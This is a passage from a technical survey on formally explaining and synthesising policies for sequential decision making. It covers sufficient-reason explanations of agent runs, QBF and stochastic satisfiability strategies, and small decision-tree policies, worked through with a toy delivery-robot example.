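This definition can explain runs that the other cannot. Suppose the robot drives from 010, reaches 000 with its battery still full, and drives again. No set of facts about 010 guarantees the second drive, because the battery could have run low on the way, and then the robot would have charged. Facts about both states can explain the run, namely that the robot had a parcel and was away from the dock, and that its battery was full after the trip. The disadvantage is that nobody could have used this explanation to predict the second drive before the first had ended.

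Sensor readings have the same effect. In GridWorld, one of the test problems, an agent moves around obstacles on a 10×10 grid. Its inputs are its own coordinates, the target's coordinates, and four sensor readings that show how close the nearest obstacles are. The first state does not show obstacles further along the path. For one eight-step run, the smallest explanation had five facts: some of the location inputs in the first state and one sensor reading in the sixth.

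Bassan and colleagues compare four ways of computing such explanations. Unrolling, the naive method described earlier, puts k copies of the network in one query. The "independent" method explains each step separately and joins the results, which is fast but usually doesn't produce a minimal explanation.

The incremental method starts with all the facts about all k states and deletes facts from the first state, then from the second, and so on. While it works on step i, the facts kept for the earlier states already force the earlier actions, and every later state is still completely fixed. A lemma shows that the solver therefore needs to check only whether the action at step i can change. The query needs the transition rules for the earlier steps, but it needs only one copy of the network because the earlier actions are known.

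In the run from 101 to 001, the robot charges and then drives. If deletion leaves b = 1 and d = 1 for the first state, then b = 0 and d = 1 can be deleted from the second, because they follow from the rules for charging. But p = 0 must stay, because without it the second state could be 011, where the robot charges instead of driving. The resulting explanation is that the robot had a low battery and was at the dock, and then had no parcel. This uses three facts, while "low battery and no parcel at the start" explains the run with two. As with single decisions, a minimal explanation need not be the smallest.

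Read literally, the definition lets a later fact count as evidence about an earlier state. Suppose we know only that the robot was at the dock at first and had no parcel one step later. The robot drives from the dock only when it has no parcel, and it picks one up on the trip, so it must have charged instead. Charging leaves the parcel unchanged, so the robot had no parcel at the start either, and without a parcel it charges only on a low battery. The fact b = 1 is therefore redundant, and the incremental method's answer is not minimal under this reading. The answer is still sound, and it is minimal in a stricter and more natural sense, in which the facts up to each step must force the action at that step.

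The fourth method, reverse enumeration, looks for the smallest explanation through contrastive examples. It finds changes to a single state that would alter its action, then works backwards to see whether the run could have produced them. There are three possible results:

- The change is possible on its own. After the drive from 010 to 000, the battery could have been low instead, whatever the first state was.
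- The change is possible only together with changes to earlier states. In the run from 101 to 001, the robot could have had a parcel in the second state only if it had one in the first.
- The change is impossible. In the same run, the battery could not have been low in the second state, because the robot had just charged it.

The method discards impossible changes, extends dependent ones back to the earlier states, and computes a smallest set of facts that includes at least one from every contrastive example. For the run from 101, this set is b = 1 and p = 0 in the first state.

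### Results on GridWorld and TurtleBot

Bassan and colleagues recorded 100 GridWorld runs of 6 to 14 steps. They explained each full run and the shorter runs formed by its opening steps, for a total of 931. The time limit was three hours per step. The averages below cover only the runs that each method finished explaining.

| Goal | Method | Mean time (s) | Mean number of facts | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
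| Minimal explanation | Unrolling | 304 | 33 | 98% |
| | Independent steps | 1 | 34 | 99.9% |
| | Incremental | 1 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Smallest explanation | Unrolling | 405 | 14 | 29.8% |
| | Independent steps | 4 | 35 | 98.3% |
| | Incremental | 1,396 | 7 | 17.9% |
| | Reverse enumeration | 39 | 7 | 99.7% |

The incremental method found a minimal explanation as quickly as treating the steps independently did, and with roughly half as many facts. Finding the smallest explanation was much harder. The incremental method has to go through every combination of explanations for the separate steps, and it ran out of time on more than four-fifths of the runs. Reverse enumeration solved nearly all of them.

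The other test problem was TurtleBot, a wheeled robot that steers by laser distance readings, tested on 647 runs of up to eight steps. Joining independent explanations gave an average of 24 facts per run, compared with 6 for the incremental method. The gap is large because the robot mostly turned on the spot in these runs. Each 30° turn shifts the readings along by one sensor, so the readings at one step determine most of those at the next. The incremental method had less of an advantage in speed, averaging 764 seconds against 1,084 for unrolling. Reverse enumeration found the smallest explanation for 96.8% of the runs, in 267 seconds on average.

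Bassan and colleagues also checked whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are enough to guarantee the actions. For single GridWorld decisions, LIME's top features were enough in 15% of cases and SHAP's in 2%. On TurtleBot, the rates were 20% and 23%. For runs of three or more steps, neither tool exceeded 2.1% on either problem. The test was strict because it limited each tool to the number of features in the smallest valid explanation. Even so, the results show that a short list of top-ranked features is not necessarily a sufficient reason.

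All of these networks were tiny, with two layers of 8 units for GridWorld and two of 32 for TurtleBot.

### Explaining an outcome instead of every action

Some work since 2023 tries to make the queries faster. *FAME* (2026) computes explanations of single decisions using abstract interpretation, which bounds a network's outputs for a whole set of inputs at once. This avoids testing facts one after another, and it produced explanations for a ResNet, a much larger type of image network. The explanations still guarantee the output but may include unnecessary facts, and the method can estimate how many. *FAME* is not designed for sequences, but the 2023 algorithms reduce a sequence to queries about single decisions. They could therefore use faster tests of this kind, although the explanations would be longer.

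Other researchers still choose to explain one action at a time. Elashkin and Grumberg argue that when a competent agent makes a sudden, catastrophic mistake, such as driving a taxi into a wall, that single action is what needs explaining.

Both 2023 definitions require the exact sequence of actions, although people often care only about the result. *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* (Frenkel and Rutman Moshe, 2026) instead explains why an infinite run has some property written in linear temporal logic, such as "user 2 never gets access". The facts in these explanations are events, meaning particular inputs at particular times.

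Frenkel and Rutman Moshe use the example of an unfair arbiter, a controller that grants two users access to a shared resource. It grants every request from user 1, but once user 1 has made a request, it never grants one from user 2. In a run where both users make requests at every step, user 2 never gets access, and a single event, user 1's request at time 0, is enough to explain this. Explaining the complete sequence of grants would require infinitely many events. They prove that even when a minimal set of events is infinite, one can always choose a minimal set that eventually repeats and so has a finite description. Checking an explanation is PSPACE-complete.

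They also allow the reason itself to be a temporal property. For example, user 1 gets access at some point because "user 1 makes a request at some point". There is always exactly one most general reason of this kind. In the arbiter example, it describes every input that leads to the result. Selvey and colleagues rejected as unhelpful a formula that lists all the states with the same action. The most general reason is the temporal counterpart of such a formula, although in this example it is short.

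A sufficient reason is not always a cause. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Suzy broke the bottle, but "Billy threw a rock" is still a sufficient reason for the broken bottle because his rock would have broken it anyway. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe recommend causal analysis for assigning blame and sufficient reasons for learning how to reproduce a result. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) applies causal analysis to agents in MDPs using structural causal models, which are equations that specify how each variable depends on others. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) lists several related methods, including one that reduces a large reinforcement learning system to a small causal model that responds to interventions in the same way.

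### When actions have uncertain results

The main gap in the 2023 methods is their handling of chance. Selvey and colleagues assume that each action has exactly one result. The definition of Bassan and colleagues allows several possible results, but only by adding facts about what happened in the run under study. It does not cover other possible outcomes or their probabilities. The systems of Frenkel and Rutman Moshe are also deterministic once the inputs are fixed. One could treat random events as inputs, but the explanation would then leave out their probabilities.

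Selvey and colleagues propose explaining a tree instead of a sequence. The tree would branch wherever an action has several possible results, and an explanation would have to force the policy's action on every branch whose probability is above zero. They leave this to future work, but the robot at 110 can serve as an example. The explanation for driving, p∧¬d, leaves out the low battery, which is what makes this drive dangerous. In a two-step tree, the robot either gets stranded or arrives with a low battery and charges. With a full battery it could not have been stranded, so the tree would be different, and the explanation therefore has to include b = 1.

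The tree grows quickly, since with two possible results per action, 20 steps produce over a million branches. Unlikely branches also count as much as likely ones, so a freak event could add facts to the explanation. The theorem would not carry over to every environment either, because it requires actions with fixed effects and many real actions have conditional ones. Suppose that driving in the rain makes the parcel wet. If we don't know whether it is raining, then after the trip we know that the parcel is wet if and only if it rained, but a list of known facts cannot record this link. Knowledge about which states are possible causes a similar problem. Selvey and colleagues point out that their fast algorithm may then return an explanation that is not minimal, although the naive method still works in both cases.

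Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, base their explanations on probability but do not provide the guarantee. Their method, history explanation with predicates (HXP), takes a recorded run and a predicate that is true in its last state, such as "the agent won", and scores how much each of the agent's actions mattered for this outcome. An action's score is the probability that the predicate holds k steps later if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy, minus the average of the same probability over the other available actions. Scores range from −1 to 1.

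Suppose the robot drives from 001, arrives at 110, drives again and gets stranded. We take "stranded" as the predicate and look two steps beyond each action. The second drive strands the robot with probability 1/4, while charging would have avoided this, so the second drive scores 1/4. After the first drive, the probability is 1/8, because the battery runs low half of the time. Charging instead would have carried the same risk, because the robot would have stayed at 001 and driven one step later. The first drive therefore scores 0, and the method correctly identifies the second as the mistake. If we looked only one step ahead, the first drive would score 1/8, because charging would have postponed the danger beyond that step.

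Comparing an action with the average of its alternatives is questionable. Suppose an action succeeds half of the time, and one of its three alternatives always succeeds while the other two always fail. The action scores 1/2 − 1/3, or +1/6, and so counts as good, although the agent could have chosen an action that always succeeds.

Calculating the scores exactly requires following every possible future, and the number of futures grows exponentially with k. Saulières and colleagues prove that the problem is #W[1]-hard, which suggests that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Their approximation assumes that the last few transitions always have their most likely result. On five-step runs of Connect4, treating the last four transitions this way cut the average time from 21.5 seconds to 0.33 seconds.

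The average similarity between the approximate and exact scores ranged from 0.92 to 0.995, where 1 means identical. However, this measure can be high even when the approximate scores are uninformative. In one run of Frozen Lake, where an agent slides around on ice and must avoid holes, the exact scores were −0.32, 0.32, −0.26, −0.29 and −0.12. Giving every action a score of 0 would still produce a similarity of 0.86. A more informative result is how often the approximate and exact scores agreed on the most important action, which was 87% of the time in Frozen Lake, 88% in a problem with drones, and 76% in Connect4.

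For longer runs, *Backward explanations via redefinition of predicates* (Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, 2024) works backwards from the end and again uses prime implicants. In its example, Bob is no longer hungry at the end of the day, and eating was the most important of his last few actions. The method then takes the state just before he ate and finds a minimal set of facts that made success at least as likely as it was in that state. Here, those facts are that he was hungry and his fridge was full. They become the new predicate, and shopping was the most important of the actions before that state. The explanation is that Bob went shopping and then ate.

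Each search covers only a few steps, so the time needed to score the actions grows linearly with the length of the run instead of exponentially. The facts have to work in only a chosen fraction of the states that share them, because facts that work in all of those states are often too specific. This looser requirement makes the new predicates harder to find, since the method has to count states instead of looking for a single counterexample. Explaining a run of 12 actions took 2 to 13 seconds.

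Even so, the predicates soon become too specific to be useful. In a Connect4 game that the agent won, the first new predicate described part of the board, but the next one specified the whole position. Earlier moves then scored close to 0, because none of them made that exact position likely. Still, three of the four moves that the method selected helped build the winning diagonal.

The fractions are also rough, because Saulières and colleagues estimated each one from at most ten states. In the drone problem they required the facts to work in 100% of states, which would be a guarantee if they had checked every state. But a set of facts that works in only 90% of states would pass ten random checks about 35% of the time.

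## Writing a strategy with quantifiers

Besides using a solver to examine an existing policy, we can write a quantified formula stating that a good policy exists. The formula alternates between the agent's actions and their outcomes: there exists a first action such that, for every outcome, there exists a second action such that, for every outcome, the run meets the requirements. If the formula is true, it has a strategy, which is a rule for choosing each action based on the outcomes so far. An agent can follow this rule, so the strategy is a policy.

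### The robot over two steps

Suppose the delivery robot starts in state 001, at the dock with a full battery and no parcel. For two steps, it must not get stranded or charge a full battery. Let a₁ and a₂ be its actions, where 1 means "charge" and 0 means "drive". Let w₁ and w₂ be 1 for bad luck on a drive, which drains a full battery or strands the robot if the battery is already low.

The battery starts full, so the robot may not charge at the first step, which gives ¬a₁. After the drive, the battery is low exactly when w₁ = 1. The robot may then charge only if w₁ = 1, and it gets stranded if w₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The formula is therefore

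∃a₁ ∀w₁ ∃a₂ ∀w₂ [¬a₁ ∧ (¬a₂ ∨ w₁) ∧ (¬w₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ ¬w₂)].

We can evaluate the formula from the inside out. The last clause has to be true for both values of w₂, so it reduces to ¬w₁ ∨ a₂. Together with ¬a₂ ∨ w₁, this requires a₂ = w₁. Since a₂ comes after w₁ in the formula, we can choose this value, and the formula is true. The strategy is to drive first, then charge exactly when the battery has become low.

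If the robot had to choose both actions in advance, the formula would start with ∃a₁ ∃a₂ ∀w₁ ∀w₂, and it would be false. Driving and then charging fails when w₁ = 0, because the battery is still full, and driving twice fails when w₁ = w₂ = 1.

The trained policy does not meet the requirements either. It drives in 001 and again in 110, where it has a parcel and a low battery, so bad luck on both drives strands it. The simpler policy "charge exactly when b" meets them.

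The strategy fixes the action only in states 001, 010 and 110. Of the 2⁸ = 256 policies for the robot's eight ordinary states, all 32 that agree with the strategy in these three states meet the two-step requirements. One of them is the trained policy with its action in 110 changed to "charge". But this policy fails over three steps, because charging in 110 leads to 011, where it charges a full battery. "Charge exactly when b" works for any number of steps, since it never drives on a low battery and never charges a full one.

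A strategy may also choose different actions in the same state at different steps, because it responds to the whole history of outcomes. To find a memoryless policy, one can give each state its own existential variable for the action and put all these variables first. The formula then has the form "there exists a policy such that, for all outcomes, ...", with a single quantifier alternation. The robot problem needs eight such variables, but a problem with n Boolean state variables would need 2ⁿ.

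*Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) describes how an SMT solver handles formulas of the form "there exists, for all". The solver proposes values for the existential variables, then searches for values of the universal variables that refute them. Each refutation becomes a new constraint, which rules out the failed proposal and possibly others. Suppose the solver first proposes the robot's trained policy. That policy fails if the robot has bad luck on both drives, and requiring success in that case leaves 64 of the 256 policies. If the next proposed policy charges in 010, it fails when the robot has good luck on the first drive, and requiring success in that case too leaves the 32 policies that work.

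### Trees and Skolem functions

Coste-Marquis, Fargier and colleagues (2006), in *Representing Policies for Quantified Boolean Formulae*, define strategies recursively, under the name "policies":

- For a formula with no quantifiers left, the only strategy is the empty one. It succeeds if the formula is true.
- For a formula that starts with ∃x, a strategy is a value for x followed by a strategy for the rest.
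- For a formula that starts with ∀x, a strategy consists of one strategy for x = 0 and another for x = 1.

This definition produces a tree that branches at each universal variable. The robot's tree starts with "drive", then branches on w₁ and continues with "drive" on one branch and "charge" on the other. Both branches split again on w₂, but no action follows. Each path through the tree is one possible run, and the strategy succeeds if every path makes the formula true.

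The same strategy can be written as Skolem functions, one for each existential variable. Here they are a₁ = 0 and a₂ = w₁. A Skolem function computes the response from the earlier universal variables, for example with a circuit, instead of listing the response to every history as a tree does.

The choice of form affects how easily one can check a strategy. A program can check a tree in time polynomial in the tree's size by evaluating every path, but the tree may be enormous. Skolem functions may be much smaller. Substituting them into the formula leaves only universal variables, and a SAT solver can then search for a counterexample. For the robot this leaves

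(¬w₁ ∨ w₁) ∧ (¬w₁ ∨ w₁ ∨ ¬w₂),

which is always true because each clause contains both w₁ and ¬w₁. Such checks have practical value. Coste-Marquis and colleagues report that in two evaluations of QBF solvers, a third of the submitted solvers turned out to be incorrect.

### When no action works in some states

A false formula has no strategy that always succeeds, but one may still succeed in most cases. Suppose an engineer writes two rules for the robot: charge when the battery is low, and drive when carrying a parcel. With a = 1 for "charge", the formula

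∀b ∀p ∃a [(b → a) ∧ (p → ¬a)]

is false, because the rules conflict when the robot has both a low battery and a parcel.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues therefore allow partial strategies, which may declare failure instead of choosing a value. A partial strategy is sound if every choice it makes satisfies the formula. A strategy that always declares failure is sound but useless, so the goal is a maximal sound strategy, which for a ∀X∃Y formula declares failure only where no choice would work. For the robot, such a strategy must choose driving when the battery is full and there is a parcel, choose charging when the battery is low and there is no parcel, and declare failure when the battery is low and there is a parcel. When the battery is full and there is no parcel, it may choose either driving or charging, so there are two maximal sound strategies. The engineer can see from either one where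 the rules conflict.

For some formulas it is easier to find a maximal sound strategy than to find out whether it ever fails. The robot's two rules are equivalent to the DNF

(¬b ∧ ¬a) ∨ (¬p ∧ a).

Each term combines a condition on the state with a choice of action, so we can read off the strategy: if the battery is full, drive; otherwise, if there is no parcel, charge; otherwise, declare failure. This takes polynomial time for any DNF. But checking that the strategy never declares failure is coNP-complete, because it means checking that the conditions cover every state.

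### How large a strategy can get

Consider the formula

∀x₁ … ∀xₙ ∃y₁ … ∃yₙ [(y₁ ↔ x₁) ∧ … ∧ (yₙ ↔ xₙ)].

In this example, each assignment of the x variables requires a different response, so a list of responses has 2ⁿ entries, or 1,048,576 for n = 20. But the Skolem functions are trivial because each yᵢ copies xᵢ.

Coste-Marquis and colleagues offer two remedies for ∀X∃Y formulas, where X and Y are sets of variables. The first is decomposition, which has two kinds. One splits the formula into cases, each pairing a condition on X with a condition on Y, as in the DNF example. A SAT solver then finds one suitable response for each case. The number of cases ranges from one to 2 to the power of |X| or |Y|, whichever is smaller. Splitting into cases does not help with the copying formula, which needs all 2ⁿ cases.

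The other kind of decomposition divides Y into groups that do not constrain each other once X is known, finds a strategy for each group and merges the results. In the copying formula, every yᵢ forms its own group, so n short rules replace the list of 2ⁿ responses. If only a few variables link the groups, one can separate them by considering each value of those variables.

The second remedy is to compile the part of the formula after the quantifiers into a form such as an OBDD or a DNNF. A program can then quickly fix the given values of X in the compiled form and find values for Y that make the formula true. The compiled form contains every successful response, so the program's method of picking one determines the strategy.

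Formulas with more alternations also require the right variable order. *Propositional Fragments for Knowledge Compilation and Quantified Boolean Formulae* (Coste-Marquis, Le Berre and colleagues, 2005) proves that a QBF can be evaluated in polynomial time if its OBDD tests the variables in the same order as the quantifiers. For the robot, that order is a₁, w₁, a₂, w₂. If the orders may differ, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for an ordinary formula.

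Coste-Marquis and colleagues prove that no way of representing maximal sound strategies, including circuits, is always small and quick to evaluate unless all of NP lies in P/poly. Like the argument about compiled forms, the proof adds switches to a formula. Each variable of a CNF gets two universal switches, one to force it to be true and one to force it to be false. A maximal sound strategy then returns failure exactly when the CNF contradicts the switched-on literals.

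### Extracting every strategy

Solvers often return much less than a strategy. One example is qasp2qbf, a tool for quantified answer set programming. In answer set programming, a program consists of rules, and its solutions, called answer sets, may contain only facts that the rules support. The quantified version adds "for all" and "there exists". The tool translates these programs into quantified Boolean formulas (QBFs), but returns values only for "there exists" variables that come before any "for all". If the program starts with "for all", the user learns only whether a strategy exists.

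Diéguez and Stéphan (2026), in *Extracting Policies from Quantified Answer Set Programs*, give an algorithm that finds all the strategies. Their example starts with ∀x ∃z and has two rules: z implies x, and z may be either true or false. In ordinary logic there are two strategies, "z is always false" and "z equals x". Under answer set semantics only "z equals x" remains, because no rule supports x when x is true and z is false.

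The algorithm works through the quantifiers from the outermost inwards and tries three values for each variable: false, true and "true by default". The third value identifies assignments that contain unsupported facts, so the algorithm can discard the strategies that lead to them. Diéguez and Stéphan also show that two published definitions of quantified answer set programming are not equivalent. In their example, a strategy exists under both definitions, so a yes-or-no answer would not reveal the difference, but one definition also allows a strategy that leads to something other than an answer set of the program.

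Diéguez and Stéphan have written a prototype but have not yet analysed the algorithm's complexity. The algorithm tries three values for every variable, so a program with 20 quantified variables leads to more than a billion cases.

### Strategies that explain a failure

When a formula is false, its negation is true, and a strategy for the negation shows how the original can fail. If the robot has to fix both actions in advance, no plan is safe. The strategy for the negation sets w₁ to the opposite of a₂ and always sets w₂ to 1. If the plan is to drive and then charge, the battery stays full during the drive, and charging it then breaks the rule against charging a full battery. If the plan is to drive twice, the robot gets stranded.

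In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues use such strategies to explain why a shield cannot exist. A shield is a component that overrides a trained agent's unsafe actions. Tools can build one automatically from a specification, but sometimes the environment can force a violation whatever the shield does. The environment's full strategy may be too complicated to read, so Rodríguez and colleagues look for a short one.

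In one example, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the system responds with an integer y. The specification has two rules:

- If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
- If x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x.

The environment wins by choosing 1 and then 2, because the second y would have to be greater than 1 and less than 2. This strategy is unconditional, meaning it doesn't depend on the system's responses. A solver needs only a formula of the form ∃∀ to find such a strategy.

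A conditional strategy responds to what the system does, so its formula alternates. In another example, the environment first chooses a number from 5 to 9. If the system responds with a negative y, its next y must be greater than 9. Otherwise, its next y must be at most 9. The environment then chooses 10, which requires y to be less than 10, or 18, which requires y to be greater than 18, whichever contradicts the system's obligation. The choice between 10 and 18 is a Skolem function of the first y. (The paper prints it with the switch at 5 instead of 0, which would let the system escape with a first response from 0 to 4.)

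The same specification also has an unconditional strategy, but it takes four steps instead of two. Rodríguez and colleagues see no general answer to which strategy explains the failure better. They suggest using both, since each may reveal a different flaw in the specification.

Unconditional strategies are much easier to compute than conditional ones. Rodríguez and colleagues tested 16 specifications, first replacing conditions on numbers with Boolean variables, which took 3 to 7 seconds. A QBF solver then took 8 to 14 seconds to search for unconditional strategies of up to 100 steps. Searching for conditional strategies took 341 to 5,343 seconds for just ten steps, and at 20 steps half of the cases produced no result. However, an unconditional search can miss a violation that depends on the system's responses, while a conditional search that finishes finds every violation possible within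 the chosen number of steps.

### One transition rule for many steps

Quantifiers can also make a formula shorter. Suppose that every action has exactly one result and we want to know whether a 16-step plan reaches a goal. The standard SAT encoding has a copy of the variables for every point in time and a copy of the transition rule for every step:

start(X₁) ∧ T(X₁, X₂) ∧ T(X₂, X₃) ∧ … ∧ T(X₁₆, X₁₇) ∧ goal(X₁₇).

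A QBF can use a single copy of the rule T by repeatedly halving the plan. For a sixteen-step plan, it states that there is a midpoint M such that, for both values of a new variable y, there is an eight-step path. This path runs from the start to M if y = 0 and from M to the goal if y = 1, so the formula needs only one description of an eight-step path for both halves. Halving it in the same way gives four steps, then two, then one. The universal ("for all") variables here only select a part of the plan and do not represent chance.

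In *Planning as Quantified Boolean Formula*, Cashmore, Fox and Giunchiglia compare this "flat" encoding with their own "compact tree" encoding. The flat encoding uses most of its variables to make the ends of adjoining parts equal. The compact tree avoids this because each copy of the variables represents a different point in the plan. For four steps, it has a midpoint M and another state X, which lies between the start and M if y = 0 and between M and the goal if y = 1. The compact tree needs more copies of the transition rule than the flat encoding but far fewer variables.

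| Encoding | Steps | Copies of the transition rule | Copies of the variables between start and goal | Universal variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 16 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Flat QBF | 16 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Compact tree QBF | 16 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| SAT | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 0 |
| Flat QBF | 1,024 | 1 | 32 | 10 |
| Compact tree QBF | 1,024 | 20 | 10 | 9 |

Cashmore and colleagues tested both QBF encodings on standard planning problems, with a limit of 30 minutes per formula. The solver DepQBF solved 68 problems with the compact tree and 58 with the flat encoding, and QuBE7 solved 61 and 39. Each solver solved every problem with the compact tree that it solved with the flat encoding.

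The shorter formulas saved memory. Across seven planning domains, DepQBF with the compact tree used on average between 68 and 524 megabytes, while the SAT-based planner SATPLAN'06 used between 437 and 2,095. But the QBF approach was faster only on some of the smaller problems, and its running time grew much more quickly. The SAT planner was also basic and lacked later improvements. These tests date from 2012, so they are weak evidence of how today's solvers would compare.

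Halving works because a plan is a single path with a single midpoint. When actions have several possible results, a policy produces a different path for each combination of outcomes, so there is no single midpoint to choose. The alternating formulas for such policies usually return to using one copy of the transition rule per step.

### Putting the probabilities back

"For all" gives every outcome the same weight, whether its probability is 1/4 or one in a billion. Suppose the robot, again starting from 001, has to deliver a parcel within two steps without getting stranded, and is now allowed to charge at any time. It has to drive twice, once to collect the parcel and once to deliver it. Bad luck on both drives would strand it, so the formula is false, however unlikely that is.

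Stochastic satisfiability, or SSAT, replaces "for all" with a randomised quantifier. R(p)x means that x is true with probability p. A formula then has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false:

- With no quantifiers left, the value is 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false.
- For ∃x, it is the larger of the values for x = 0 and x = 1.
- For R(p)x, it is p times the value for x = 1, plus 1 − p times the value for x = 0.

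The value is the highest probability of success that any strategy can achieve. For the delivery, the formula starts with ∃a₁ R(1/2)w₁ ∃a₂ R(1/4)w₂, and the robot drives first. If w₁ = 0, driving again always succeeds. If w₁ = 1, driving again succeeds with probability 3/4, while charging makes the delivery too late. The value is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8. The trained policy drives both times, so it achieves this value. "Charge exactly when b" was the better policy under the earlier requirements, but it is worse here because it delivers in time with probability only 1/2.

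SSAT can also compare plans that fail under "for all". Under the earlier requirements, driving twice succeeds with probability 7/8, and driving and then charging succeeds with probability 1/2. If the robot can respond to its battery level, the value is 1. As long as every random outcome has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the value is 1 exactly when the formula with "for all" is true.

The idea comes from *Games against nature* (Papadimitriou, 1985). The usual yes-or-no question is whether the value reaches a given threshold. According to *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019), Papadimitriou proved this question PSPACE-complete, so adding probabilities leaves the problem in the same complexity class as QBF. *Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability*, by Littman, Majercik and Pitassi, connected it to planning under uncertainty and to inference in belief networks, and gave algorithms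 for solving it. Littman and Majercik then built a planner that translates probabilistic planning problems into SSAT, described in *Contingent planning under uncertainty via stochastic satisfiability* (2003).

A randomised variable has only two values and a fixed probability, so an encoding sometimes needs several of them. For example, it can use two variables to choose among three moves with equal probability. The first is true with probability 1/3 and selects the third move. If the first is false, the second, which is true with probability 1/2, decides between the other two moves. Probabilities that depend on the state also need extra variables. Over longer runs, the robot would need two variables per step, one with probability 1/2 for driving on a full battery and one with probability 1/4 for driving on a low one.

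### Solvers that return a policy with its probability

Until recently, SSAT solvers reported a probability but not a complete strategy that achieves it. *SharpSSAT* (Fan and Jiang, 2023) presents a solver that returns both. It tries values for the variables and simplifies the formula after each choice. If the formula splits into parts that share no variables, it solves each part separately and multiplies the results. It also stores the value of each part it solves, so when different histories lead to the same remaining problem, it solves that problem only once. Algorithms for MDPs save work in the same way by computing one value per state instead of one per history.

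SharpSSAT records its choices in a graph and converts the graph into Skolem functions. Fan and Jiang report that it outperformed four earlier solvers, DC-SSAT, Prime, ClauSSat and ElimSSAT. *A Sharp Leap from Quantified Boolean Formula to Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability Solving* (Chen, Huang and Jiang, 2021) introduced ClauSSat, which adapts a technique from QBF solvers and adds model counting. Fan and Jiang extended ClauSSat to return strategies too. SharpSSAT found more compact strategies than this extended version in less time, but needed more memory.

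A strategy proves that its probability of success is achievable, but not that this probability is the highest possible. In an example from Fan and Jiang, x₁ is true with probability 0.4, and the formula requires y₁ to equal x₁ and also constrains a second existential variable. A strategy that always sets y₁ to true succeeds with probability 0.4, although copying x₁ would succeed with probability 1. Likewise, "charge exactly when b" proves only that the robot can deliver its parcel in time with probability at least 1/2.

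Other formulas restrict what a strategy may respond to. *DPER* (2022) solves formulas in which all the choices come before all the random variables, and returns the maximum probability and the choices that achieve it. For the robot's earlier requirements, these would be 7/8 and "drive twice". *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* lets a formula specify which random variables each choice may depend on, so it could describe a robot that knows whether it has a parcel but cannot measure its battery. This extra freedom raises the complexity to NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers may need certificates of exponential length.

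"For all" is still useful in problems that involve both chance and an opponent. For example, if people could load parcels onto the robot whenever they liked, nobody could give that event a reliable probability. *An ASP-based approach to Solving General Stochastic Two-Player Games* (He and Thielscher, 2026) combines all three quantifiers: "there exists" for the player, "for all" for the opponent and a randomised quantifier for chance. The value of a formula that starts with ∀x is the smaller of the values for x = 0 and x = 1, so it is the probability of winning against the strongest possible opponent. Mixing worst cases with averages need not make a problem harder in theory. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) notes that maximising expected reward in the worst of several possible environments, over a fixed number of steps,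 is PSPACE-complete even when the agent sees only part of the state, as is planning for a single such environment.

He and Thielscher write the game as an answer set program with these three quantifiers and one copy of the rules per step. They then translate the program into such a formula and pass it to a solver that handles all three quantifiers. On small versions of Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect-4 and Nim with added randomness, this method was competitive with an ordinary search through the possible moves. They suggest using it for endgames, where only a few moves remain and the formula stays short.

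## Producing a small policy that people can read

A prime implicant explanation covers only one decision, and a strategy from a solver can be as hard to read as a neural network. Someone who wants to understand a whole policy needs a version short enough to read in full. For the delivery robot, "charge exactly when the battery is low" is about as short as a useful policy can be. Its decision tree has one test, while the trained policy's has three.

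The shorter policy also performs better than the trained one. Starting at the dock with a full battery and no parcel, the trained policy makes an average of 21 decisions and delivers an average of seven parcels before the robot gets stranded. The shorter policy delivers at the same rate, one parcel every three steps in the long run, and never strands the robot. But it does not explain the trained policy. In state 110, where the robot has a low battery and a parcel and is away from the dock, the shorter policy charges and the trained one drives. An engineer who read the shorter policy as a description of the trained one would miss the decision that strands the robot.

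There are three ways to obtain a readable policy, with different guarantees.

| Approach | Agreement with the original | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the original exactly | Complete, in every state that the rewriting covers | The same, if it covers every state the policy can reach |
| Fit a surrogate to the original | Only as high as tests show | A bound follows from the rate of disagreement, but it is often too loose to use |
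| Search for a new small policy | None | Known exactly if the MDP is known, and the best possible for that size if the search finishes |

If the small policy replaces the network, its tests are the reasons for the robot's actions, so it doesn't need to agree with the network to explain them. If the network stays in control, the small policy explains a decision only where the two agree.

Exact rewriting is easier if it covers only the states the policy can reach. From its usual start, the trained robot never has a parcel or a low battery at the dock, so "charge when the battery is low and there is no parcel" describes its behaviour completely. This rule uses two tests instead of three and still shows that the robot drives on a low battery when it has a parcel.

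### Searching for a small decision tree

Giving up a little reward can make a policy much smaller. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze in which each move has a 10% chance of taking the robot to the wrong neighbouring cell. The optimal policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average, and the smallest decision tree for it has depth 4, meaning up to four tests in a row. The best policy with a tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps on average.

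A small policy can sometimes be optimal, because a problem can have many optimal policies. In some experiments, an optimal policy fitted into a tree of depth 2, while the one computed by Storm, a widely used model checker, did not fit into a tree of depth 5. Tools that rewrite a given policy cannot find a different, simpler one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues' tool, dtPaynt, searches for the best tree of a given depth. It starts from a template, a tree with a fixed shape and blank entries. Each inner node has blanks for a variable and a bound, which form a test such as "x ≤ 3", and each leaf has a blank for an action. An SMT solver can then determine whether the blanks can be filled in so that the tree represents a given policy π. For every leaf and every state s that π can reach, the solver is given the constraint that if the tests lead s to that leaf, the leaf's action is π(s).

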